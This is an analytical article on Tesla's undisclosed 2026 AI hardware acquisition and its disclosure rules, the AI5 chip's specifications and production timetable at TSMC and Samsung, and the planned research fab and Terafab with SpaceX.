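Electrek's objection to Tesla's secrecy applies regardless of how much the deal diluted shareholders. In April it argued that investors "have a right to know what they're paying for", and in July it called Tesla's silence conspicuous for a company that posts on X about every small robotaxi expansion. It also contrasted the deal with the SpaceX stake, which was the same size but was discussed at length in Tesla's shareholder letter.

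The SpaceX comparison is weaker than it looks because Musk runs both companies, and US rules require a company to disclose significant transactions with businesses connected to its executives. The same rules would have applied to the purchase of the AI hardware company if Musk or another Tesla insider had owned a substantial part of it.

Electrek also wrote that Tesla's previous acquisitions had been far smaller, citing $96 million of purchases in 2019. That leaves out SolarCity, the solar installer Tesla bought in 2016 for more than $2 billion in stock. Tesla had to disclose a lot about that purchase because SolarCity was a listed company and both companies' shareholders voted on it.

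No such vote was necessary in 2026. Nasdaq, where Tesla's shares trade, generally requires one when a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing stock to buy another company. The other main US disclosure rules also have thresholds, and a purchase of $1.95 billion is small for a company of Tesla's size:

| Requirement | Threshold | Tesla's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt report on completing an acquisition of assets | More than 10% of the buyer's total assets, or about $14.4 billion for Tesla | 1.4% |
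| Prompt report on selling unregistered shares | At least 1% of existing shares, or about 37.6 million for Tesla | At most about 0.14% |
| Prompt report on signing a major agreement outside ordinary business | The agreement is "material" | Open to argument |

A "prompt report" here means a Form 8-K, which a company must normally file within four business days. Only the last row leaves much room for dispute. US securities law sets no fixed percentage for materiality. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

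The purchase looks immaterial relative to Tesla's assets or market value, but much larger relative to its profit. The $1.73 billion of contingent equity equals almost half of the $3.8 billion that Tesla earned for its shareholders in 2025, although any expense would probably be spread over several years. Investors might also care about the technology regardless of its price, since much of Tesla's market value rests on its AI plans. Tesla probably had a defensible case for not filing an 8-K, but it was reasonable for critics to question the decision.

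Recording the purchase as an asset acquisition also let Tesla avoid naming the company in its accounts, which it would have had to do for a material business combination.

Tesla was legally allowed to keep quiet, and in April Electrek suggested two possible reasons it did: the deal might not have been final, and Tesla might not have wanted competitors to know the target. Both are sensible, since an announcement could have invited a rival bid or job offers to the engineers, and the target's identity might have revealed Tesla's chip plans.

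By July the deal had closed, so competition was the only remaining reason for secrecy. That could justify withholding the company's name and perhaps the technical details. A rival seems less likely to have benefited from knowing how much of the $1.73 billion depended on deployment, or how many years the employees had to earn it. Shareholders could have used both facts to estimate the eventual cost.

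## The AI5 chip, from finished design to production

Tesla has disclosed very little about the technology it bought, but Musk has been promoting the company's own next chip, the AI5, since mid-2024. In April 2026 Tesla announced that it had finished designing the chip, which it calls an inference processor. Musk expects volume production to begin around mid-2027.

### Robots before cars

Tesla designed its earlier inference chips for cars, but the first AI5 chips will go into Optimus robots and data centres. On the April earnings call, Musk said the AI5 was "not immediately needed in the car", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026). In November, the owner of an older Tesla asked on X when new cars would get the chip. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Musk's reply: "It's going to Optimus. Cars will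 remain at AI4." Musk added that AI4 was enough for "superhuman driving".

A robot probably needs the bigger chip more than a car does, because it has to see and plan a route like a car but also keep its balance, use its hands and talk to people. Musk still expects cars to switch to the AI5 eventually. In April he gave no date but said AI4 would one day be so old that Tesla's orders would be the only reason to keep open the factory that makes it, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026).

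### Size, compute and power

Most of the AI5's specifications come from Musk's remarks rather than a Tesla data sheet, as cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) pointed out in October. For now, the figures are more like design targets than measured results.

The chip takes up about half a reticle, so it should measure roughly 430 square millimetres. A full reticle, the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, is about 858. To fit the chip into half that area, Tesla removed AI4's conventional graphics processor and its image signal processor, which cleans up raw camera data, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says Tesla's next-gen AI5 chip is 40x faster than AI4*. Tesla could drop them because, as with its first chip, it has no other customers to serve. A small chip is also cheaper, because more of them fit on a wafer and each is less likely to contain a defect.

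HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026) put the AI5's compute at 2,000–2,500 trillion operations a second, without naming a source or stating the precision of the arithmetic. Musk has compared one AI5 to Nvidia's Hopper generation and a pair of them to its successor, Blackwell. An H100, the best-known Hopper chip, does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the figure fits his comparison. (Someone may simply have worked it out from that comparison.)

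*Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reported that Musk has also claimed the AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products at around 10% of the cost. Nvidia's margins make the cost claim more plausible. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so a company that could make an identical chip for itself would pay only about 25% of Nvidia's price. The rest of the saving would have to come from the AI5's smaller size and cheaper memory. But nobody outside Tesla has tested the AI5, and an advantage on Tesla's own networks wouldn't carry over to everything people run on Nvidia's chips.

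### What "ten times" measures

Musk's claims about the AI5's gains over AI4 range from three times to 40 times. They mostly measure different things.

| Claimed gain over AI4 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 40 times | Speed on the most favourable tasks |
| 12 times | Overall power, loosely defined |
| 10 times | Raw compute, in Musk's recent statements |
| 8 times | Raw compute, in an earlier list |
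| 5 times | "Useful" compute |
| 9 times, now 6 times | Memory capacity |
| 5 times | Memory bandwidth |
| 3 times | Work done per unit of energy |

Most of these numbers appear in Briefly's *Elon Musk reveals new information on Tesla's AI5 chip for self-driving*. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026), the "ten times" refers to raw computing power, meaning how many multiplications and additions the chip could do if its arithmetic units never had to wait. The "12 times" figure comes from Faisal, and the term "useful" compute comes from Notebookcheck.

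When Musk introduced the "40 times" figure in October 2025, he said it applied "by some metrics", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. A gain that large is plausible for an operation that AI4 handles badly, for instance one that it has to imitate in many small steps because it lacks the right circuit. It has much less effect on a whole network. Suppose AI4 takes 100 milliseconds over a job and spends 20 of them on operations that the AI5 does 40 times faster. If the AI5 does everything else eight times faster, the job takes:

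20 ÷ 40 + 80 ÷ 8 = 10.5 milliseconds

The overall gain is 9.5 times, which is much closer to eight than to 40.

The multiples for raw compute (ten) and useful compute (five) could also differ because Tesla's AI4 computer contains two chips. One AI5 with ten times the compute of a single AI4 chip would have five times the compute of the pair. Or "useful" may account for the time that the arithmetic units spend waiting for memory. Musk didn't give enough detail with these multiples to show which explanation, if either, is right.

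These figures give a rough idea of the AI5's power draw. A chip that does eight times as much work and is three times as efficient uses about 2.7 times as much power (8 ÷ 3) at full load. In a car, that would reduce the range somewhat. In a robot, which has a far smaller battery, it could noticeably reduce how long it can run between charges.

### Why memory limits the size of a driving model

A neural network's weights have to fit in the chip's memory. If each weight takes one byte, a network with 10 billion weights needs 10 gigabytes (GB), and the memory must also hold camera images, intermediate results and other software. Each AI4 chip has 16 GB of memory.

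The memory's speed matters as well as its capacity. A large network doesn't fit in the small, fast memory on the chip itself, so the chip has to fetch the weights from separate memory chips every time it runs the network. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can fetch per second. A data centre can fetch each weight once and use it for many customers' requests, but a car has only its own latest images to process. On the April call, Musk described memory bandwidth as the "choke point" for inference.

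The table shows how this works for a network that has to run 36 times a second, using Electrek's figure of about 384 GB a second for AI4 and Musk's "five times" for AI5.

| | AI4 | AI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 16 GB | 96 GB |
| Bandwidth | 384 GB a second | 1,920 GB a second |
| Most weights the chip can read 36 times a second | 10.7 GB | 53 GB |

In both cases the chip runs out of bandwidth before memory. (If Electrek's 384 GB covers both AI4 chips together, the limits are half as high.) Too little bandwidth was also the problem with Hardware 3. It has an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, so by the same calculation its limit would be about 1.3 GB, and more memory would not have raised it.

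The AI5's memory bandwidth is uncertain. Tom's Hardware counted 12 memory packages in Musk's photograph of a sample and estimated 768–1,536 GB a second, but it assumed they were graphics memory. Musk has since described the memory as LPDDR5, a low-power type common in phones. Even 1,920 GB a second would be well below the H100's roughly 3,350, so the comparison with Hopper overstates the AI5's performance on large networks that process one input at a time.

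Tesla originally planned to give each AI5 chip 144 GB of memory, nine times as much as an AI4 chip. On October 1 Musk cut this to 72 GB to secure enough memory for Optimus production and reduce the cost. A day later he raised it to 96 GB, because otherwise Tesla would have been the only company using the lowest-density version of LPDDR5, according to cnBeta. Tesla could make these changes six months after finishing the chip because the memory sits in separate packages around the processor, which can be swapped without redesigning the processor.

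IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026) reported Musk's argument that the memory cut would have a negligible effect on Optimus because bandwidth, the more likely bottleneck, stays the same. He seems to be right for a single fast network. In the example above, the AI5 couldn't use more than 53 GB however much memory Tesla installed. The argument is weaker for a robot that keeps several networks ready at once, or runs a big, slow one for conversation and planning. A network that runs twice a second could fill the whole 96 GB and leave most of the bandwidth free. Micron expects a humanoid robot to need more than 200 GB, but it makes memory and would presumably benefit from the sales.

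### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | Tesla plans mass production for 2026 |
| November 2025 | Musk expects samples and limited units in 2026, and volume production in 2027 |
| April 2026 | Tesla completes the final design |
| July 2026 | A Samsung engineer announces the tape-out of Samsung's version, and Musk gives mid-2027 as the volume target |
| September 2026 | Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, reportedly starts production early |

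The first two dates come from TrendForce (2025). Musk gave the mid-2027 target on the second-quarter earnings call and said development was going very smoothly, according to 황 (2026), in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*.

The sample that Musk showed in April was marked "KR 2613", which indicates that it was made in Korea in the 13th week of 2026, in late March. Yet Musk posted the picture to congratulate his team on taping out the chip, and a foundry can't make a chip before it has the design. Most likely, the sample came from an earlier version and the April design included corrections. If so, Tesla has already been through one of the slower steps in developing a chip.

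Samsung's version of the AI5 taped out three months after Musk had thanked Samsung for its help with a finished chip. Samsung spent that time fitting Tesla's design to its own manufacturing process, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). James Kim, a Samsung engineer, announced the tape-out on LinkedIn and deleted the post after the press noticed. Samsung declined to comment.

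*Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September that production had begun. This probably meant samples and small trial batches, because Samsung still had to make samples and have Tesla test them. cnBeta described it as trial production.

The mid-2027 target seems achievable for TSMC's version of the AI5, if TSMC has the capacity, but it leaves almost no room for a mistake with Samsung's. Tesla's first car chip took 11 months to get from tape-out to volume production, including a round of corrections. Counting from April 2026, the AI5 has about 14 months, but Samsung's version has only 11 or 12. Samsung is also using a new process in a new factory, whereas the first chip used a mature process in an established factory.

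Samsung's yield, the share of chips that work, is another risk. According to Nam, the market assumes that yields on Samsung's 2 nm process have passed 60%. But yield depends heavily on chip size, so that figure alone isn't enough to estimate how many AI5s Samsung can deliver. If the 60% referred to a phone chip of 100 square millimetres, a chip 4.3 times as large would need 4.3 such areas to be free of defects. Its yield would be 0.6 to the power of 4.3, or about 11%. Real chips do better than this simple formula predicts because designers include spare parts that can replace faulty ones, and Samsung has time to improve.

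### One chip from two foundries

Tesla first planned to have TSMC make the AI5 alone, and added Samsung in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's new AI5 chip is 40x more performant*. Both will make it in the United States, TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Taylor. (Samsung also has a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla for later chips.)

Tesla probably wants a second supplier mainly to secure enough chips. Demand for AI chips has outgrown TSMC's capacity, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that this could push customers towards other foundries even though TSMC has better technology. Musk has predicted that the AI5 will be one of the most-produced AI chips ever, which would be hard to achieve if Tesla relied on TSMC alone and had to wait behind other customers. A second supplier also lets Tesla bargain over prices and keep building robots if one factory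 has trouble.

The drawback is that Tesla has to pay for part of the design twice. Both versions can use the same logic, the description of what the chip computes. But for each foundry, engineers have to build that logic from the foundry's own library of transistors and memory cells, place and wire these components, and check that signals arrive on time. Each version also needs its own testing and photomasks (the stencils for printing the circuits). The photomasks cost tens of millions of dollars at these process nodes.

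Tesla hasn't disclosed what the second version costs. If the cost were $150 million, for example, it would add $1,500 per chip over 100,000 chips, which is far too much, but only $15 per chip over ten million, a reasonable price for a backup supplier. Using two foundries therefore makes sense only if Tesla needs a very large number of AI5 chips.

Musk has said the Samsung and TSMC versions will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC* (Jin, 2026) describes how their transistors differ. TSMC's 3 nm process uses FinFETs, in which the gate, which switches the current on and off, wraps around three sides of a thin fin of silicon. In Samsung's 2 nm process, the gate surrounds the silicon completely, which reduces leakage and can save power. Some reports say both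 versions use a 2 nm process, but the more detailed ones consistently give 3 nm for TSMC.

The Samsung chip won't necessarily be better, because node names are marketing labels. A "2 nm" chip from one company can be slower than a "3 nm" chip from another. The two versions could differ in cost, power draw and top speed. Tesla needs its software to behave the same way on both, so it would probably have to run both at a speed the slower one can reach.

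### The queue for 3 nm wafers

In late November 2026, Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reported that Global Unichip (GUC) had won the AI5 work at TSMC. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) describes the report, which TrendForce had cited. GUC is a design house, which means it turns customers' logic into physical designs and orders the wafers for them. TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder, with 34.84%, and its only foundry.

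GUC has a limited allocation of TSMC's 3 nm capacity. According to the report, GUC will prioritize Google's Axion processors and Microsoft's in-house chips, and will be unable to meet its customers' demand in 2027 even though TSMC has given it many more wafers. Large-scale use of the AI5 in cars might then not begin until 2028. 财联社's *特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产？* (2026) explained that GUC favors cloud companies because their orders are steadier and more profitable. TSMC's stake in GUC doesn't help much, because TSMC allocates capacity according to factors such as customers' prepayments and finances.

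财联社 went further and wrote that the AI5 was unlikely to reach mass production at all in 2027, which would contradict Musk's target. But its explanation supports only the weaker claim, since it expected GUC to receive some wafers for the AI5 and Tesla to use those chips in Optimus first. Neither Tesla nor GUC responded to the report.

Tesla would need far more wafers to supply its cars than its first robots. A wafer holds roughly 130 chips of the AI5's size, or about 80 working ones at a 60% yield. Putting two chips in each of the 1.64 million vehicles Tesla delivered in 2025 would have taken around 800 wafers a week. A first batch of 50,000 robots with two chips each would take about 1,250 wafers in total.

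The report comes from unnamed supply-chain sources, so it deserves some caution. It also concerns only TSMC's half of the supply, and if production at Taylor starts well, it could make up for part of the shortage. Tesla had already decided in April to keep the AI5 out of cars for now, so the 2028 date mostly limits how soon it could reverse that decision, rather than delaying its current plan.

### What it means for cars with AI4

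Tesla's cars and robotaxis will have to use AI4 for self-driving for at least the next year. The Cybercab, too, should launch with AI4 hardware, according to Digital Today's *Tesla next generation AI6 chip delayed again*.

Tesla has some evidence that AI4 is good enough. In April 2026 it was already offering robotaxi rides without a human supervisor in Austin, Dallas and Houston. According to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026), Musk told shareholders in December that the driving software on AI4 was about ten times as efficient as at the beginning of 2025, and that Tesla had not yet reached the chip's limit. If that's right, better software has helped AI4 as much in two years as AI5's extra compute would.

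But Tesla gave owners of Hardware 3 cars a similar assurance from 2019, and now has roughly four million cars to upgrade. Electrek noted that Musk has a motive to be optimistic, since he doesn't want customers to wait for AI5 before buying a car. A few driverless services in selected cities don't prove that AI4 can handle every road a customer might choose.

Electrek saw another warning sign in the "AI4 Plus", an upgrade that Musk announced in April for production in 2027, because a computer that is already sufficient shouldn't need an upgrade. It would have 32 GB per chip instead of 16, but only about 10% more compute and bandwidth. The modest bandwidth gain suggests that Tesla wasn't mainly trying to run much larger driving networks. Musk presented the upgrade as a move to newer memory, and by November Tesla had a good financial reason to make that move, because rising memory prices had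 roughly doubled the cost of making AI4, according to 박 (2026), in *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설*. By then, Musk had reduced the planned memory of an upgrade called AI4.5 from 32 GB to 24 GB, saying that the chip would struggle to use all 32. This may be the AI4 Plus under a new name, although Electrek had used "AI4.5" for a different computer that Tesla began installing in some cars in January.

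If AI4 turns out to be insufficient, fitting the AI5 into existing cars could be difficult. The AI5 draws 2.7 times as much power, so it may need better cooling and a different power supply, unless Tesla runs it well below full speed or replaces two AI4 chips with a single AI5 and gives up the backup.

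## Tesla's plan to manufacture chips itself

While TSMC and Samsung make all of Tesla's chips, Tesla can't build robots faster than the two foundries can supply chips for them. Musk hopes to remove that limit by having Tesla manufacture chips as well as design them. He has two projects for this, which news reports often treat as one. One is a research fab that Tesla owns, on the campus of its factory in Austin, Texas. The other is the Terafab, a far larger plant that Tesla plans to build with SpaceX.

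The two projects are easy to confuse because both began in Austin. When Musk announced the Terafab in March 2026, he described two facilities there, one making chips for Tesla's cars and robots and the other for SpaceX's data centres in space, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin*. In April Tesla separated the two, writing that the partnership with SpaceX "begins with the Tesla-owned Research Fab". By August the Terafab had moved to Grimes County, a rural area near College Station.

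| | Research fab | Terafab |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing new chip designs quickly | Volume production |
| Builder | Tesla | SpaceX, with Tesla as a partner |
| Floor area | Probably 2 million square feet | 100 million square feet |
| Cost | About $3 billion | More than $16.8 billion for the first phase, $55–119 billion for up to four |
| Latest known state | Early construction in July 2026 | Start of construction in December 2026 |

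### The research fab

Tesla broke ground on the research fab in April, and SpaceX calls it a precursor to the Terafab, according to ConstructConnect News' *Project Spotlight*. The floor area comes from CRE Daily's *SpaceX JV Targets Texas Chip Campus Near College Station*, which reported that Tesla had filed plans for a research building of that size beside its factory. In July Tesla said the project was "still in its early stages".

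A finished AI computer needs three things that usually come from different factories. Logic chips, such as the AI5, do the arithmetic. Memory chips hold the network's weights, and they need their own manufacturing process because they store each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. Advanced packaging then mounts chips close together on a shared base, with thousands of short connections between them. On the July earnings call that Tesla (2026) held with investors, Musk said the research fab would do all three under one roof, and would also test chips and make its own photomasks. He didn't think such a building existed "anywhere on Earth". (Samsung makes logic, memory and packages itself, but at several sites.)

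Musk mainly wants to develop chips faster. Each round of test chips for Tesla's first car computer took three or four months. With everything on one site, engineers could make a new photomask, process a few wafers, package the chips and test them without shipping anything or waiting for another company. Musk said this would let Tesla try "high-risk, high-payoff bets" on new designs.

Putting everything in one building can't remove all of the delay, because an advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand processing steps, which take weeks even when nothing goes wrong. At a commercial foundry, wafers also spend a lot of time in queues because the foundry has to keep its expensive machines busy. A research fab can avoid these queues by leaving machines idle until an urgent wafer arrives, which is wasteful for production but useful for learning about chips.

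### The Terafab

The name refers to SpaceX's aim of making enough chips each year to draw one terawatt (a trillion watts) of power, about twice the average electricity use of the United States. The plant would make chips for Optimus, the Cybercab and data centres in orbit, and Musk says it will be the largest building on Earth, according to *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant* (Stimson, 2026).

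The project's reported cost rose from about $20 billion in March to $25 billion in April and $55–119 billion in May, according to capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, which concluded that the figure had "roughly sextupled in eight weeks". But the later figures cover more construction. The $55–119 billion range is for up to four phases, according to SpaceX's application for tax relief, which appears in the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026). The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). Its cost is slightly less than the March figure for the whole project.

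The 100 million square feet can't all belong to the first phase either. At $16.8 billion, the building would cost $168 a square foot, roughly the same as an ordinary warehouse, while Tesla's research fab comes to about $1,500 a square foot.

SpaceX has committed itself to much less than $119 billion. It told the state that each phase could make chips on its own, and that it would finish each one before deciding whether to build the next. It expects to build the first between 2026 and 2028. Craven, the state's deputy comptroller, gave 2029 to 2031 as the dates for the second. That phase would include about $23.8 billion of spending in one of the two local school districts, according to SpaceX's *Project Description*.

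Local and state officials have backed the project. Grimes County's commissioners voted 4–1 for a tax abatement on June 3, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX’s Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. The two school districts followed in July with agreements worth an estimated $1.66 billion in tax relief, Strategic Partnerships reported, and the state added a $30 million grant. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported on December 3 that SpaceX had broken ground and filed construction permits.

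Intel joined in April and said it would help design and build the factory, according to Hawkins's *Intel to Partner with Elon Musk on Terafab AI Chip Factory*. It could contribute a manufacturing process for advanced logic chips, which neither Tesla nor SpaceX has. SpaceX does have a packaging plant in Bastrop, Texas, and in 2025 it announced an expansion there of more than $280 million, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To SpaceX* (2025). Musk has told analysts that Intel's next process, 14A, will be "probably fairly mature" by the time the Terafab scales up, according to Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises*.

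### How many wafers Tesla would need

On the July call, Musk said Tesla couldn't scale up Optimus without the Terafab because "we simply won't have enough AI chips". Tesla had written in April that it expected to need more chips than the industry's existing and planned factories could make. ConstructConnect News reported that Musk has also presented the plant as protection against geopolitical risk. It cited the analyst Ben Bajarin's view that TSMC's tight capacity strengthens the case for making chips in-house.

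The geopolitical argument is fairly weak for logic chips, since TSMC and Samsung will both make the AI5 in the United States. The supply argument depends on how many cars and robots Tesla builds. A rough estimate requires several assumptions:

- Tesla's car factories run at their full stated capacity, about 2.4 million vehicles a year. (It delivered 1.64 million in 2025.)
- The two planned Optimus lines reach one million and ten million robots a year.
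- Every car and robot has two AI5-sized chips, each with 96 GB of memory.
- A logic wafer gives 80 working chips, as it would at a 60% yield.
- A memory wafer gives 3,000 GB, a rough figure for current technology.

For the cars, that means 4.8 million chips a year. Dividing by 80 gives 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month.

| | Chips a year | Logic wafers a month | Memory wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
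| 2.4 million cars | 4.8 million | 5,000 | 12,800 |
| First Optimus line | 2 million | 2,100 | 5,300 |
| Second Optimus line | 20 million | 20,800 | 53,300 |
| Total | 26.8 million | About 28,000 | About 71,000 |

The cars and the first robot line together need about 7,000 logic wafers a month. Samsung's older Austin factory was making around 50,000 a month in 2019, so this is a large order but within the industry's capacity. Tesla would need the output of a big factory only if the second Optimus line came close to its target of ten million robots. Musk qualified that target with the words "sort of aspirationally" and said that scaling up production would be insanely difficult.

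Memory supply looks like a tighter limit than logic. Under these assumptions, memory takes about two and a half times as many wafers, and Tesla has to compete for it with every company building data centres. On the July call, Musk thanked Micron for "a very significant allocation" at reasonable prices, which suggests Tesla had been worried about getting one. The limited supply is probably the best argument for including memory in the plan, although making it would require Tesla to master a second manufacturing process.

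This demand falls far short of a terawatt. Even if each of the 26.8 million chips drew 500 watts, a high estimate for a chip in a robot, they would draw 13 gigawatts in total, or just over 1% of the Terafab's annual target. Reaching the full terawatt would take two billion such chips and about two million logic wafers a month, the output of some 40 factories like Samsung's in 2019. Tesla would also use some chips in its own data centres, but nearly all of the rest would have to go to SpaceX. The largest version of the Terafab therefore depends much more on Musk's plans for computing in orbit than on robots.

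### The case against

A chip factory costs almost as much when it is half empty as when it is full. If the first phase made only logic chips and its owners spread the $16.8 billion over five years, they would have to cover $3.4 billion a year. That is about $10,000 a wafer at 28,000 wafers a month, but about $40,000 at the 7,000 a month that Tesla's cars and first robot line would need. Neither figure includes wages, materials or electricity. TSMC reportedly charges around $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, which covers all of these costs and its profit. So unless the second robot line succeeds or SpaceX buys most of the output, Tesla would do better to keep buying chips from other manufacturers.

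The first phase might not reach 28,000 wafers a month. A 2 nm logic factory with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs very roughly $25–30 billion, so $16.8 billion might buy capacity for about 30,000, leaving nothing for memory or packaging. Samsung, which has made chips in Texas since the 1990s, has invested about $40 billion there, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor* (2025).

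In its tax application, SpaceX wrote that without relief from school taxes, the Terafab's return would fall below the company's minimum and it would probably build in another state. The relief for the first phase in one school district was about $130 million on a $10.3 billion investment. If the project depends on relief that small, it is barely worth building. It seems more likely that SpaceX wrote what applicants have to write to qualify.

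Yield, the share of chips that work, could matter more than the construction cost. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether most of its chips work or hardly any do. If Tesla, as a newcomer, got 20% of its chips to work instead of 60%, it would need 84,000 logic wafers a month instead of 28,000, and each working chip would cost three times as much. Engineers improve yield by finding the causes of defects one by one over many thousands of wafers. TSMC and Samsung have done this for decades on wafers that large customers paid for.

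Musk's answer is to draw on Intel's experience through 14A and to learn in the research fab first. This is sensible and could save years, but engineers have to retune a process for each factory's machines. Musk's description of 14A as "probably fairly mature" was also a forecast, since Intel was still developing the process. Intel isn't obliged to stay, either. Tom's Hardware noted that if Intel and Tesla left, the Terafab would have no process developer or significant customer, which "might ruin the whole project".

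Equipment is scarce too. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it sells a few dozen a year, mostly to established chipmakers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he had spoken to Musk about the Terafab and found him "very serious", according to an article that the Texas Comptroller quoted. ASML would be selling Musk the machines, so Fouquet has little reason to discourage him. Tesla and SpaceX had also approached Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, which make other chipmaking equipment.

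On the July call, a Barclays analyst asked whether Tesla was nearing the limit of how much capital it could spend efficiently. Musk replied that he had told his team to spend as fast as possible "without it being too wasteful", because finishing sooner was worth more than saving money. That is reasonable for a factory whose products will sell, but less so for a chip plant, because buying the machines early doesn't much shorten the years it takes to learn to make chips, and the machines lose value in the meantime.

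Tesla and SpaceX will need outside foundries whether or not the Terafab works. Musk thanked TSMC and Samsung on the same call for investing "tens of billions of dollars" in capacity suitable for Optimus and robotaxis. SpaceX said in its S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it expected to keep buying much of its computing hardware from others, and warned that the Terafab might be late or fail. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't strong evidence that SpaceX expects the Terafab to fail.

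### What the 2026 forecast included

Tesla's spending forecast for 2026 included the research fab but, judging by Taneja's remarks in January and April, not the Terafab. In July he repeated the $25 billion forecast and said capital spending would keep growing for two or three years, partly because of investments "for semiconductor fab". He didn't say which fab, or whether the forecast now included any spending on the Terafab.

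It may hardly have mattered in 2026. Texas taxes property on its value at the start of the year, and the Texas Comptroller published estimates for the part of the first phase that lies in the Anderson-Shiro school district:

| Start of year | Estimated taxable value |
|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.11 billion |
| 2028 | $2.6 billion |
| 2029 | $6.6 billion |

SpaceX therefore expected to have very little in place by the end of 2026. These figures wouldn't include deposits on equipment or construction in the other school district. Still, most of the first phase's cost should come due in 2027 and 2028, and Tesla's 2026 forecast doesn't show how much of it Tesla will pay.

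### Who pays and who gets the chips

Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed on how to share the Terafab's costs when SpaceX filed its S-1 in May. SpaceX wrote that the two companies had only "a general framework for the future development of Terafab" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). Each project would need a separate agreement on timelines, milestones and capital spending, which SpaceX said had "not yet been determined". On the July call, Tesla's general counsel, Brandon Ehrhart, mentioned the framework but gave no terms.

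SpaceX described two types of chip, one for Tesla's robots and vehicles and one for its own computers in orbit, but did not say how production would be split between them. In the tax application, it said a "consortium" of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI (now part of SpaceX) was leading the project, but the governor's announcement names only SpaceX as the builder.

Tesla's costs would vary widely with the terms. Half of the first phase would cost it $8.4 billion, about as much as all of its capital spending in 2025. Half of $119 billion would be nearly $60 billion, more than the $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. In July Taneja said Tesla was arranging to borrow up to $30 billion for its investments in general. If Tesla instead bought chips from a factory that SpaceX owned, it might pay nothing up front, but it would gain another supplier rather than its own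 production and would have to wait behind SpaceX whenever chips ran short.

Shareholders worry about these terms because Musk runs both companies and owns a large part of each. Suppose he owned 20% of Tesla and 40% of SpaceX, and an agreement made Tesla overpay SpaceX by $1 billion. His Tesla shares would lose $200 million and his SpaceX shares would gain $400 million, while Tesla's other shareholders would lose $800 million. Musk might never think of the agreement this way. Tesla's own stake in SpaceX, at less than 1%, is far too small to make up for a bad deal. Independent directors usually negotiate such agreements to protect shareholders, but Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* that Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs Tesla's compensation and governance committees, had joined SpaceX's board in February.

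A merger would make the split irrelevant, since one company would pay for the factory and use all of its chips. When an analyst asked about combining the companies in July, Musk said that their work overlapped more and more, "especially with Terafab", but that he couldn't discuss a merger on an earnings call. In October, Lambert argued that several details in Tesla's proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before its annual meeting, were consistent with preparations for a merger. If the companies merged, the conflict for Tesla's shareholders would be over the price of SpaceX instead of the price of chips. They would also take on a share of the whole Terafab, including the much larger part intended for orbit.

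## AI6 and the return of Dojo

Samsung is due to make the AI6, Tesla's next chip after the AI5, despite the plans for the Terafab. In 2025 the two companies signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make the chip on a 2 nm process at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. The contract runs until 2033, according to 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese summary of Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. Both articles cover a roadmap that Tesla presented in November 2026. The roadmap doesn't show the Terafab making the AI6 on Intel's 14A process, even in the 2030s.

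Tesla's $16.5 billion order buys relatively few chips for a company that wants to build millions of robots a year. If Samsung charged $25,000 a wafer, Tesla would get 660,000 wafers, or 11,000 a month over five years of production. If the AI6 were the size of the AI5, Tesla's cars and first Optimus line would need about 7,000 wafers a month at full output. The second Optimus line would raise that to 28,000, so Tesla would have to order much more.

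### Uses and dates

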